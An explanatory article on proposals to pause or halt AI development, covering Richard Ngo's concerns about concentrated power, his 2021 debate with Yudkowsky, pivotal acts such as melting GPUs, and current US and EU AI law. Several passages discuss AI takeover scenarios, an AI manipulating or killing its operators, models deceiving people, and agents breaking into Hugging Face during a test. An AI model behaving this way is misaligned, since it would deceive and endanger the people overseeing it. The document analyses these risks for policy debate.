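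On the podcast Manifold in April 2026, Ngo described how the danger from within could end in disaster. Rival groups in the United States or China hand more and more government work to AI systems to settle their conflict. Human oversight shrinks, and the systems come to control most important policies, perhaps without a single moment when people lose control. In this scenario, a struggle for power among humans leads to an AI takeover, so protecting people from each other also helps protect them from AI.

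Ngo calls the outline very vague and says he spends most of his time on technical work. The outline would not stop anyone from training a model, so it belongs under regulation. It still overlaps with what a halt would need, since an observer who can see what a company is training could also report a breach of a compute cap.

### What Ngo has said about a pause

When asked on Manifold about a pause, Ngo said it "sounds good" if someone can find a good way to set it up, though he prefers less blunt measures. His main concern was how to design a mechanism that handles so much power without being easy to corrupt, and he wished people would spend more time on that. He expects the public to become much more frightened of AI and this fear to create the political will for drastic measures, but he finds it hard to predict which direction that political will would take.

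Ngo returned to the subject in the summer of 2026 in *What just happened?*, a series of posts on the history of alignment research. He wrote that pausing AI progress "could be extremely good" but that people could easily do it in very bad ways, and that almost nobody was thinking clearly about the difference. He considers justified trust between the main parties, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China, the only outcome in AI governance reliable enough to plan around.

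Ngo gives his most direct verdict on the campaigns to pause or stop AI in the second post of *What just happened?*, from August 2026. He is more excited about them than about the rest of the alignment community, which he thinks lacks their courage. He names Yudkowsky's TIME article as one of the few clear examples of integrity in the field. But he doubts that the campaigners can reliably tell which strategies push towards "dictator-level concentration of power". He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that a pause now would use up willingness to pause that would be more valuable later, but is sceptical of it.

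Much of the series explains why Ngo distrusts people who seek power for a good cause. Alignment researchers had planned to make alignment advance faster than AI's abilities, but Ngo says several of them helped build the systems that led to ChatGPT. He recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing that faster progress would reduce an overhang, a build-up of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump later. Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. More generally, he writes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power".

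So Ngo supports a pause, provided it is well designed. In these remarks he does not mention a compute cap, say who should run a pause, or endorse the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants.

### A reconstruction: who would hold the power in a halt?

Ngo has not worked out in detail what his views imply for such a halt. The argument below is a reconstruction that applies his premises to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan.

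Whoever enforced the halt would know where the chips were and could enter any large data centre. They would decide which research was illegal, who could own more than a few advanced chips, and when there was enough evidence to end the halt. In the United States, most of these powers would probably go to the executive branch. One president might use them honestly, and the next might raid an opponent's company on suspicion of illegal training while leaving a supporter's company alone. A halt of 40 years would span ten presidential terms. If Ngo is right that ambitious people will compete harder for control over AI as its value becomes clear, the halt has to be safe even if somebody untrustworthy gains that control.

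The enforcer would also be strongly tempted to cheat. In an open race, a government that trains a more capable model gains a lead of perhaps a few months. During a halt, it would be the only one making progress, and it could keep its lead for as long as it kept the training secret. Yudkowsky's plan exempts no government or military, but the government that runs the inspections is best placed to hide something from them.

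Ngo's sketch suggests some ways to check the enforcer. Inspectors could report to legislators from both parties as well as to the agency that employs them. Courts could review searches and prosecutions. The agency's powers could expire every few years unless the legislature renewed them. But anyone who can stop the enforcer from abusing the halt may also be able to stop the halt itself. If the powers expired during a political deadlock, companies could start training again even though nobody had shown that it was safe.

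A treaty with foreign inspectors could catch forbidden training and still leave people unprotected from their own governments. China would have strong reason to look for a secret American project, but little reason to object if a president used chip licences to punish domestic opponents, since that would not break the treaty.

The coalition itself would be even harder to check. Yudkowsky's 2023 plan relies on a group of nuclear powers that can threaten countries outside the agreement, and no court or legislature stands above such a group. Countries that had no say in the rules would have reason to doubt that the coalition was protecting everyone rather than just its own lead. Some might therefore hide their chips, and the coalition would then want more intrusive inspections. Ngo describes this loop in his warning about trying to "ensure" a good outcome.

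A halt could also provoke resistance at home. Ngo's best evidence comes from "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He believes it grew from anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force partly because AI safety advocates had attacked open-source AI. Some supporters adapted a libertarian flag to dare the government to "come and take" their AI chips. Ngo also spoke to several libertarians who moved closer to the movement because they opposed a 2024 California bill on AI safety. Others replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any slowdown. Both explanations could be right, since the core of the movement might have formed anyway while its wider support depended on what regulators tried to do.

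There is also evidence that politicians can accept strict proposals. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on binding regulation and superintelligence. Some people had advised ControlAI to talk about current issues instead, and Alfour concludes that they were wrong. But supporting a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting to send researchers to prison, so an actual halt would be a harder test of their support.

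### How strong is the argument against a halt?

The worry about power applies most strongly to a plan in which governments ban private development but continue developing AI themselves. Whichever government came out ahead would then have both the power to enforce the ban and the most capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan. Under the halt they propose, nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with, as long as everyone complied.

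Letting development continue could concentrate power too. A company or state that built a superintelligence and managed to control it might have far more power than any chip inspector. A fair comparison would therefore weigh this risk against the risk that somebody takes control of the institutions enforcing a halt.

Scher and colleagues rank the dangers differently from Ngo. They accept that governments could use AI for surveillance and oppression, which could lead to extreme concentrations of power, but they think humanity would probably survive this. They consider losing control to AI worse and harder to reverse. If that ranking is right, it would make sense to accept some risk of tyranny to prevent an AI takeover.

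On Ngo's premises, the danger of someone using a halt to seize power seems harder to separate from the danger of an AI takeover. A ruler who used the halt to take control of a country might then rely on AI to keep it, or break the halt to build a stronger AI. Either way, a halt that was easy to capture would also be worse at preventing an AI takeover. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to build in strong checks from the start. The risk of capture would be a reason to abandon the idea only if no workable design existed, and Ngo has not argued that.

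### Replies to Ngo

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he published the 2024 essay, and several readers complained that he was criticising the wrong side. They said AI companies were seeking far more power than any campaign group, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop those companies. Ngo had written that companies were strongly power-seeking too, but that people already took this into account. He has since left OpenAI and become much harsher about AI companies. In a comment on *What just happened?* he imagines Anthropic reasoning that it is too altruistic to lose ground, and so should not make significant sacrifices to support a pause. The readers' complaint still matters for a halt, because a halt would take power from the companies as well as give it to governments.

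A later reviewer of Ngo's 2024 essay thought that its advice could do little about polarisation, because American society is so deeply divided between two parties that any issue will turn partisan once it becomes important, unless the country changes how it votes. Campaigners would then have to choose between keeping AI out of the news and accepting a partisan fight, however modestly they behaved. This may be too pessimistic, since Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, but that statement was only one sentence long, and it is harder to agree on who should enforce it.

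Others doubt that better behaviour would achieve much without political force. One critic of the 2026 series argued that even a flawed regulator has more influence than a well-mannered intellectual community. This critic wanted alignment researchers to consult people in the nuclear and biotechnology industries who have experience of catastrophic risk and regulation. The critic also called the political will to act the field's biggest opportunity. Noosphere89, replying to Ngo's talk, went further and wrote that the movement should be prepared to win power struggles over AI if human survival required it. Raemon, another commenter, objected that telling people to be virtuous does not tell them what to do.

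Integrity can also leave people without the influence they need to change anything. A researcher from the group ACS made this point in a comment on *What just happened?*. In early 2023 the group saw ways to make language models more capable and decided not to publish them. It received almost no credit for this, and later had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, had an audience for his warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. Ngo replied to the researcher that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example others would find easier to follow.

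## Where do the two arguments part?

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo debated in a series of long text chats moderated by Soares. MIRI published the transcripts, along with Yudkowsky's debates with other researchers such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Ngo was then working on governance at OpenAI, and his essays on power came three years later. He and Yudkowsky spent most of the chats discussing how advanced AI would behave, and turned to governments late.

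### How hard is alignment?

Ngo agreed from the start that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment work, so people might never face the hardest version of the problem alone. He was not confident in any particular method, and he was unsure how hard the problem would be.

Yudkowsky thought humanity was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving" on its current course. He saw a less than 10% chance that a lucky surprise would save everyone, partly because nobody was prepared to take advantage of one. He still thought alignment was possible, and said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence to their specifications using simple methods that work. Extra time matters so much to him because he doubted that anyone would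 find those methods in time and apply them correctly on the first dangerous attempt.

Ngo suggested that advanced AI's first important job could be making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky considered this one of the most dangerous jobs anyone could give it, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo said his own view depended on this point.

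### Does a useful AI have to pursue goals?

Ngo thought developers might build an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less inclined to act on it. He imagined an AI trained only to prove theorems, which could become far better than any mathematician without having goals outside mathematics. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, seemed to support this view, since it could reason about many subjects but became incoherent when it ran for long. He argued that humans seek power largely because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that training on scientific problems would not reward it in the same way.

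Yudkowsky answered that very different problems require the same skill, which is searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. An AI that learns to drive red cars will be very close to one that can drive blue cars, even if nobody trains it on blue ones. Natural selection favored humans who were good at making hand-axes and outwitting each other, and their descendants were also able to build nuclear power stations.

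Ngo then considered an AI that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would be a little safer, but still dangerous. He argued that to find a plan that could change the world, the AI would have to work out how people and machines would respond to each step. A programmer could also connect it to the real world with one more line of code. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

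They also disagreed about what the huge gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that general intelligence, once it appears, quickly extends to everything. Ngo pointed out that the two species have similar brains and diverged fairly recently. He attributed the gap to humans' larger brains, a few adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture to learn from. Because AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, Ngo did not expect them to make the same sudden jump. Yudkowsky expected AI to have sudden jumps of its own, since developers can add computing power to an AI but not to a brain.

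Ngo wanted Yudkowsky's theory of goal-pursuit to have predicted something surprising that later proved true. Yudkowsky said it made plenty of ordinary predictions, for example that people who are forbidden to make money in one way will look for another. Ngo thought such predictions were too easy to be strong evidence for the theory. His demand was reasonable, because if a theory fits only what everyone already knows, there is little reason to trust what it predicts about machines that nobody has built. Yudkowsky answered that people have to act on the evidence they have, and that humans and natural selection are the only two examples of general problem-solving available.

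Ngo later wrote that he found the arguments about goal-pursuit less convincing than he had expected, but the debate raised his estimate of the risk from AI. When he wrote down what governments would have to do to reduce the danger, he saw that it was more than he could expect of them.

### Would dangerous AI arrive gradually?

Yudkowsky expected fewer than five years to pass between AI of roughly human ability and AI that could destroy the world. He did not think anyone would have time to use the weaker systems to transform the economy, partly because regulations would slow their use in construction or medicine. Ngo expected a longer period in which AI created great wealth, made scientific discoveries and gave people clear examples of misbehaviour. He thought governments would then understand the problem better before they had to make the hardest decisions.

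Even the gradual progress Ngo expected could be too fast for governments to respond. In March 2022 he told Filan that he expected a noticeable build-up to AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, but could not say whether it would last more than a couple of years. Governments took decades to treat global warming seriously, and it took months or years for COVID to change people's thinking. He did not expect the world to react quickly enough to AI unless people prepared in advance.

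That gives someone who expects gradual progress a reason to start early on building the means to stop, even if they would not use them yet. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations has little reason to wait, because the warning might last only a few months.

### How have their forecasts held up?

Ngo predicted in 2021 that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research before it matched humans in general. He thought Yudkowsky disagreed, but Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". Yudkowsky did think, however, that designing advanced molecular machines would require the dangerous kind of intelligence. The proof that AI helped to produce in November 2026 fits both men's views.

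Other forecasts separate them a little more. In 2021 Yudkowsky considered whether a larger version of GPT-3, perhaps called GPT-5, would write correct scientific papers, and his answer was mostly no. AI systems descended from GPT-3 have since produced important new mathematics, and nobody has lost control of the world to them. This favours Ngo's view that AI can do a great deal of intellectual work before it can take over. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky was asking about the same design with more layers and training, and developers have since changed how they train models. He had also guessed that mathematics would be easier for AI than other science.

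Events have fit Yudkowsky's view of goal-pursuit better than Ngo's. Ngo imagined an AI scientist that worked well for hours or days but became incoherent after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. He thought most of the danger would come from AI trained to achieve long-term goals in rich environments, and that disaster from such training was a long way off. Companies now train agents to complete long tasks, and agents like these broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during a test. Ngo may have been right that an AI trained only to answer questions would be safer, but companies wanted AI that could do more.

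Neither man predicted timing well. Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called that statement incautious and said it was only a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities. Ngo told Filan in 2022 that he largely deferred to a report whose median date for AI of human-level generality was around 2045 or 2050. That looks late compared with Christiano's 2026 forecast for the automation of AI research.

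Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a country such as the United States or Britain would make no effective, coordinated preparations for AI. Ngo thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. Carl Shulman, who joined part of the discussion, described a third possibility, in which countries would sign a pleasant, unenforced statement of AI safety principles and then all build dangerous AI anyway. Yudkowsky called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". Two years later, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had no enforcement, and their companies kept training stronger models. Governments have since done more than sign statements, as the EU AI Act shows, but they have done nothing on the scale of their response to COVID.

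### Why did Yudkowsky want a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a single action, possibly done with AI, that prevents anyone from later building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky thought one was necessary because a careful developer could not save the world just by holding back. He said that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups could build human-level AI. After that, too many others could build it, and one of them would make it powerful enough to kill everyone unless someone had used that period to stop them.

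Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He did not plan to do this, but used it to show how drastic an act would be needed to prevent disaster. He said it would be easier to align an AI to carry out the act he really had in mind, but that this act was just as unacceptable politically. He thought the act had to involve AI, because if people could prevent the disaster without it, they could already do so.

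Ngo objected that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". He suggested two milder candidates. Governments could monitor every project that might build human-level AI, closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race. Alternatively, researchers could produce evidence of the danger so compelling that the world's main decision-makers would hold back progress. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would find both too weak.

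Ngo's candidates are close to a treaty, and a treaty enforced worldwide would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act for as long as it held. The main difference is that governments can sign a treaty before anyone knows how to align a powerful AI, whereas melting the world's GPUs would require an AI that was already powerful and trustworthy. A treaty would also leave the decision to governments, which could negotiate the terms in public. A company carrying out a pivotal act would impose its decision on everyone without consulting them.

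In 2021, Ngo sounded more hopeful than Yudkowsky about such agreements. In what he called "wild speculations", he guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much competent effort as the world had needed to ban chemical and biological weapons. He also speculated that a ban by the two countries on AI above some level of autonomy might take about as much effort as the fight against climate change, and that a joint project to build human-level AI might take as much as the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000 people at its peak.

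Yudkowsky thought the comparison with chemical weapons was completely wrong. Few people had wanted chemical weapons or made much money from them, but AI was profitable, and former allies would have to close chip factories and large computing clusters. He expected this to take an effort closer to that of the First World War, including threats of military action. Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a ban on chemical weapons, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on one supply chain, in which the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the key machines. Yudkowsky had been thinking of an effort on the scale of the Second World War, and he moved some way towards the First in response. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain. Both men guessed that the world could rebuild ASML's abilities within ten years but not within two.

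Yudkowsky called for a treaty in 2023 even though he had thought one almost unachievable two years earlier, and not because he had gained faith in governments.

### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Suppose an AI company plans to use its AI to shut down all its competitors by force. It has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other companies may fear that this company will destroy the world by mistake, so they may hurry to build their own AI first. These harms start years before the company has an AI that could carry out the plan, and they remain even if it never builds one.

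Critch also argued that even if somebody has to stop reckless projects, and a company with powerful AI could do so, it does not follow that the company should act alone. Before it had such an AI, it would probably have weaker ones with surprising abilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not believed the danger was real. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI. Critch did support developing ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic weapons, but he did not want AI companies to control them.

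Yudkowsky replied that this sounded impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), since that should be much easier. Governments had seen what pandemics do and had plenty of ideas for rules, and such research was far less profitable than AI, yet they had not banned it. Another reader made the same argument but partly retracted it a year later, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work than the reader had expected.

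Some readers thought Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. One of them believed that a company acting alone was many times more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the fear it would cause. But another asked what the company would do the day after it melted the GPUs. Governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories, so it would have to defeat their armies, or somehow control them, to prevent the production of new chips. It would then be running the world, and would need an AI reliable enough to help.

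A commenter on *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested a pivotal act that isn't an attack. AI would be used to make fast, accurate software copies of human brains, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could work on the problem. This wouldn't involve melting anyone's chips, but people would still need to trust a very capable AI to make the copies, and to trust whoever owned them.

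Yudkowsky's later proposal answers part of Critch's objection, since governments would enforce the halt and announce their rules in advance. But countries that refused to join might still respond to the threat of airstrikes by speeding up AI development, much as Critch expected rival companies to do. An attempt to impose a halt could therefore make things worse even if the halt never took effect.

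### When is an attempted halt worth the risk?

A simple calculation can include both the danger of continuing and the harm an attempt might do. Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe if development continues. Let *t* be the chance that an attempted halt holds, *s* the chance of catastrophe if it holds, and *f* the chance if it fails. Finally, let *h* be the chance that the attempt itself does lasting harm, for example by starting a major war or giving someone permanent power over everyone else. The total risk of making the attempt is then:

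*h* + (1 − *h*) × [*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*]

The formula treats lasting harm and the AI catastrophe as equally bad. If the attempt does no lasting harm, the risk depends on whether the halt holds. The attempt is worth making when the total risk is lower than *b*. The numbers below are illustrations, and neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo has given them as estimates.

| | Continuing is very dangerous | Continuing is less dangerous |
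|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if development continues (*b*) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Halt holds (*t*) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Catastrophe if it holds (*s*) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe if it fails (*f*) | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Lasting harm from the attempt (*h*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total risk of attempting a halt | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Value of *h* at which the answer changes | 0.72 | 0.005 |

In the first case, the halt has only a one in five chance of holding, and a failed halt leaves the danger as high as before. The attempt is still worth making because it lowers the risk from 95% to about 84%. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of lasting harm rose above about 72%, so a person who believes these numbers can accept a very dangerous treaty.

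In the second case, the same chance of harm makes the attempt a mistake, since attempting a halt raises the risk from 20% to about 28%. The attempt makes sense only if *h*, the chance of lasting harm, is below about 0.5%. This limit is so low partly because a failed halt slightly increases the danger here, perhaps by reducing trust between countries. If a failure left the risk at 20%, the limit would still be only about 2.4%.

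The 2021 conversations were mostly about *b*. It is high if useful AI has to pursue goals dangerously and arrives with little warning, and lower if AI can do years of useful work on alignment before it is able to take over. Ngo's later writing about power bears more on *h*, because a badly designed halt could put its enforcer beyond anyone's control. It also affects *t*, since people who fear the enforcer are more likely to resist. Two people could agree completely about how AI works and still disagree about a halt because they expect different things from governments.

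Lasting harm that is less bad than human extinction should count for less than it does in the formula. A fifty-year dictatorship would be terrible, but people could eventually recover from it. Giving such harm less weight makes an attempted halt look better in both cases, and matters most in the second, where *h* determines the answer.

The second case also changes if a halt is more likely to hold. If *t* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other numbers stay the same, the attempt is worthwhile as long as *h* is below about 9%. But *t* and *h* may rise together, because the threats and searches that make a halt more likely to hold can also start wars and help someone seize power. In this example, tougher enforcement that raised *t* to 0.8 would be worthwhile only if it also lowered *h* from 10% to below about 9%.

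## How does regulating AI differ from pausing it?

The examples above compared trying to halt AI development with letting it continue, but governments can also regulate it. Under regulation, a company may train a model as long as it follows the rules, whereas a pause bars it from training one until the pause ends.

Regulating AI and pausing it have different results when a government does nothing. Suppose a legislature creates an AI agency and then argues about its budget for two years. If the law regulates AI, companies keep training stronger models unchecked during those years. If the law pauses AI until the agency is working, they have to wait. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, takes the second approach. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the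 public from AI, so the moratorium would continue if Congress never agreed on one.

### When a licence works like a pause

Like a pause, a licensing requirement forbids an activity by default, but a company can get permission by meeting a standard. How much the requirement slows development depends on how hard the standard is to meet.

Illinois has set a requirement that resembles a licence but is so easy to meet that it delays nobody. From January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's identity, its owners and whom regulators should contact. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs.

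A regulator could instead demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. If the regulator required proof that a model could not escape human control, and nobody knew how to provide it, no company would get a licence, and development would stop even if the law never mentioned a pause. Yudkowsky's test for ending a halt, "justifiable cause to believe" that a system will not kill everyone, could serve as the standard for a licence.

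A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, falls between these extremes. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a federal programme would assess powerful models, including any that can work alone for long periods or might change themselves to escape human control. Companies that refused to take part would face fines of $1 million a day. The programme could delay a model by weeks or years, depending on what the evaluators demanded.

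Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that governments that shared his view of the risk should already have rules that often lead to temporary pauses in practice. For example, they could require a company to improve its protection against theft, which might take a long time, before it trained a larger model. They could also limit how fast training compute grows.

Even a strict licence differs from a pause because it lets the first company that meets the standard go ahead alone. This rewards safety work but also gives that company a lead. A regulator under political pressure might also weaken the licence quietly by accepting a poor safety case, whereas lawmakers who wanted to end a pause early would usually have to vote to do so.

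### What the law requires now

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's 10²⁵, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California counts the compute used for later modifications as well as for the original training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

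Under all three state laws, according to the accounting firm KPMG, developers must publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident. Only California's law is in force yet. The reporting deadlines in the table come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| State | When the law takes effect | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Yearly independent audit |
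|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From January 2028 |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only a state's attorney general can enforce these laws, so members of the public cannot sue under them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

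None of this does much to slow training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed and that those that passed were modest and close to existing industry practice. New York's law differed a good deal from California's until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Writing common practice into law still has some value, since a company can no longer drop it when a competitor gets ahead. Incident reports could also give governments evidence for stricter rules, although the reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

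The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). EU lawmakers have postponed other parts of the AI Act, but the National Law Review reports that they kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest general-purpose models.

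Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. That could amount to a ban on selling a model in Europe, but the developer could keep training and using it in California.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,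 in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

### If-then commitments and the dispute of 2023

An if-then commitment is a promise to stop or add safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. In 2023 Anthropic published a set of these commitments as its "responsible scaling policy". People worried about AI argued over whether such policies would lead to a pause or replace one.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, supported the policies even though he wanted something much stricter. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. The pause would cover larger models, better algorithms and the production of the most useful chips. It might last for decades, with small steps forward whenever researchers could show that the risk was negligible. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned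 AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon, on roughly the path they were on. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky feared that this pause would be only partial, so he did not campaign for it. If only some countries stopped, researchers might move to the others. If a law stopped large training runs but not work on chips and algorithms, the accumulated improvements, known as an overhang, could make progress extraordinarily fast once the pause ended. A badly enforced law might also drive out the most careful developers while the least careful continued.

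He thought some partial pauses could be good. He thought a US law against training models larger than the best ones at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without foreign partners or strong enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

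Scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky because people could support them for different reasons. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is far-fetched, or who cares most about keeping the United States ahead, will reject an immediate pause but might still agree that companies should stop if a model shows an alarming ability. Once people accept that a pause could be necessary, they can argue about the exact conditions. He added that company policies alone were not enough, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter.

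Christiano, who helped develop the idea of scaling policies, took a similar position. He wrote that if the world were united in wanting to reduce catastrophic risk, a long, effectively enforced global pause could reduce it significantly further, though the pause would also have to restrict production of some computing hardware. But the world was not united, and he thought such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause on training in the West alone, because developers could move to countries with weaker rules and later use accumulated chips to catch up quickly.

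Critics accused companies of using scaling policies to make continued development look safe. Some readers who replied to Karnofsky's post also objected that the promises were vague. One defender pointed out that Anthropic's policy listed safeguards for a more dangerous class of models and committed the company to pausing if it did not have them. Another reader answered that most of the quoted conditions seemed to leave the decision to experts, and that none specified how long a pause would last or what would end it.

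Karnofsky hoped that company policies would help produce well-designed regulation, and this has partly happened. California now requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the most serious risks, and the New York and Illinois laws require the same, according to KPMG. But each company writes its own framework, and the duty to follow it will not make a company stop at a particular capability if the company never promised to.

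Promises to pause have also lost some credibility. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on superintelligence in September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quoted earlier promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and accused the companies of failing to back them up. The sponsors had an interest in showing that voluntary commitments had failed.

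### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Casar combines a ban, a pause and a licence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives two definitions of superintelligence from the bill's text. The first is a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, and the second is a system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do so. The first definition became narrower during September, since the summary Sanders and Casar released three weeks earlier also covered systems that only "match" human performance.

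The pause in the American bill would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold to trigger extra duties, while the bill would use it as a temporary compute cap. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who refused, for any reason, to appoint the department's leaders would therefore keep the pause in place.

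After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The most disputed part of the bill is a ban on "precursor" traits. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others are the ability to:

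- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

One trait would be enough to make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even for use inside a company.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' own press release said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that merely "automate" it. Its criminal penalties apply to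 reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The objection is strong if courts read the text literally. Current models can also deceive people, so the permanent ban might cover most of the systems that the bill is meant only to pause. The new department would then have few frontier models left to license. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. If the sponsors want to permit such work with frontier models, they could set a minimum level at which each trait triggers the ban. For example, they could ban a model that gives an untrained person serious help with a biological weapon but not one that explains textbook biology. People who want a halt may prefer the bill as it is.

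Some people who support strong action on AI think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, backs a new AI agency. He accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said other critics, some of them in the tech industry, objected to any compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

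Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the technology. When asked on a podcast how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A narrower law would have to specify whether an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a training program is taking part in recursive self-improvement.

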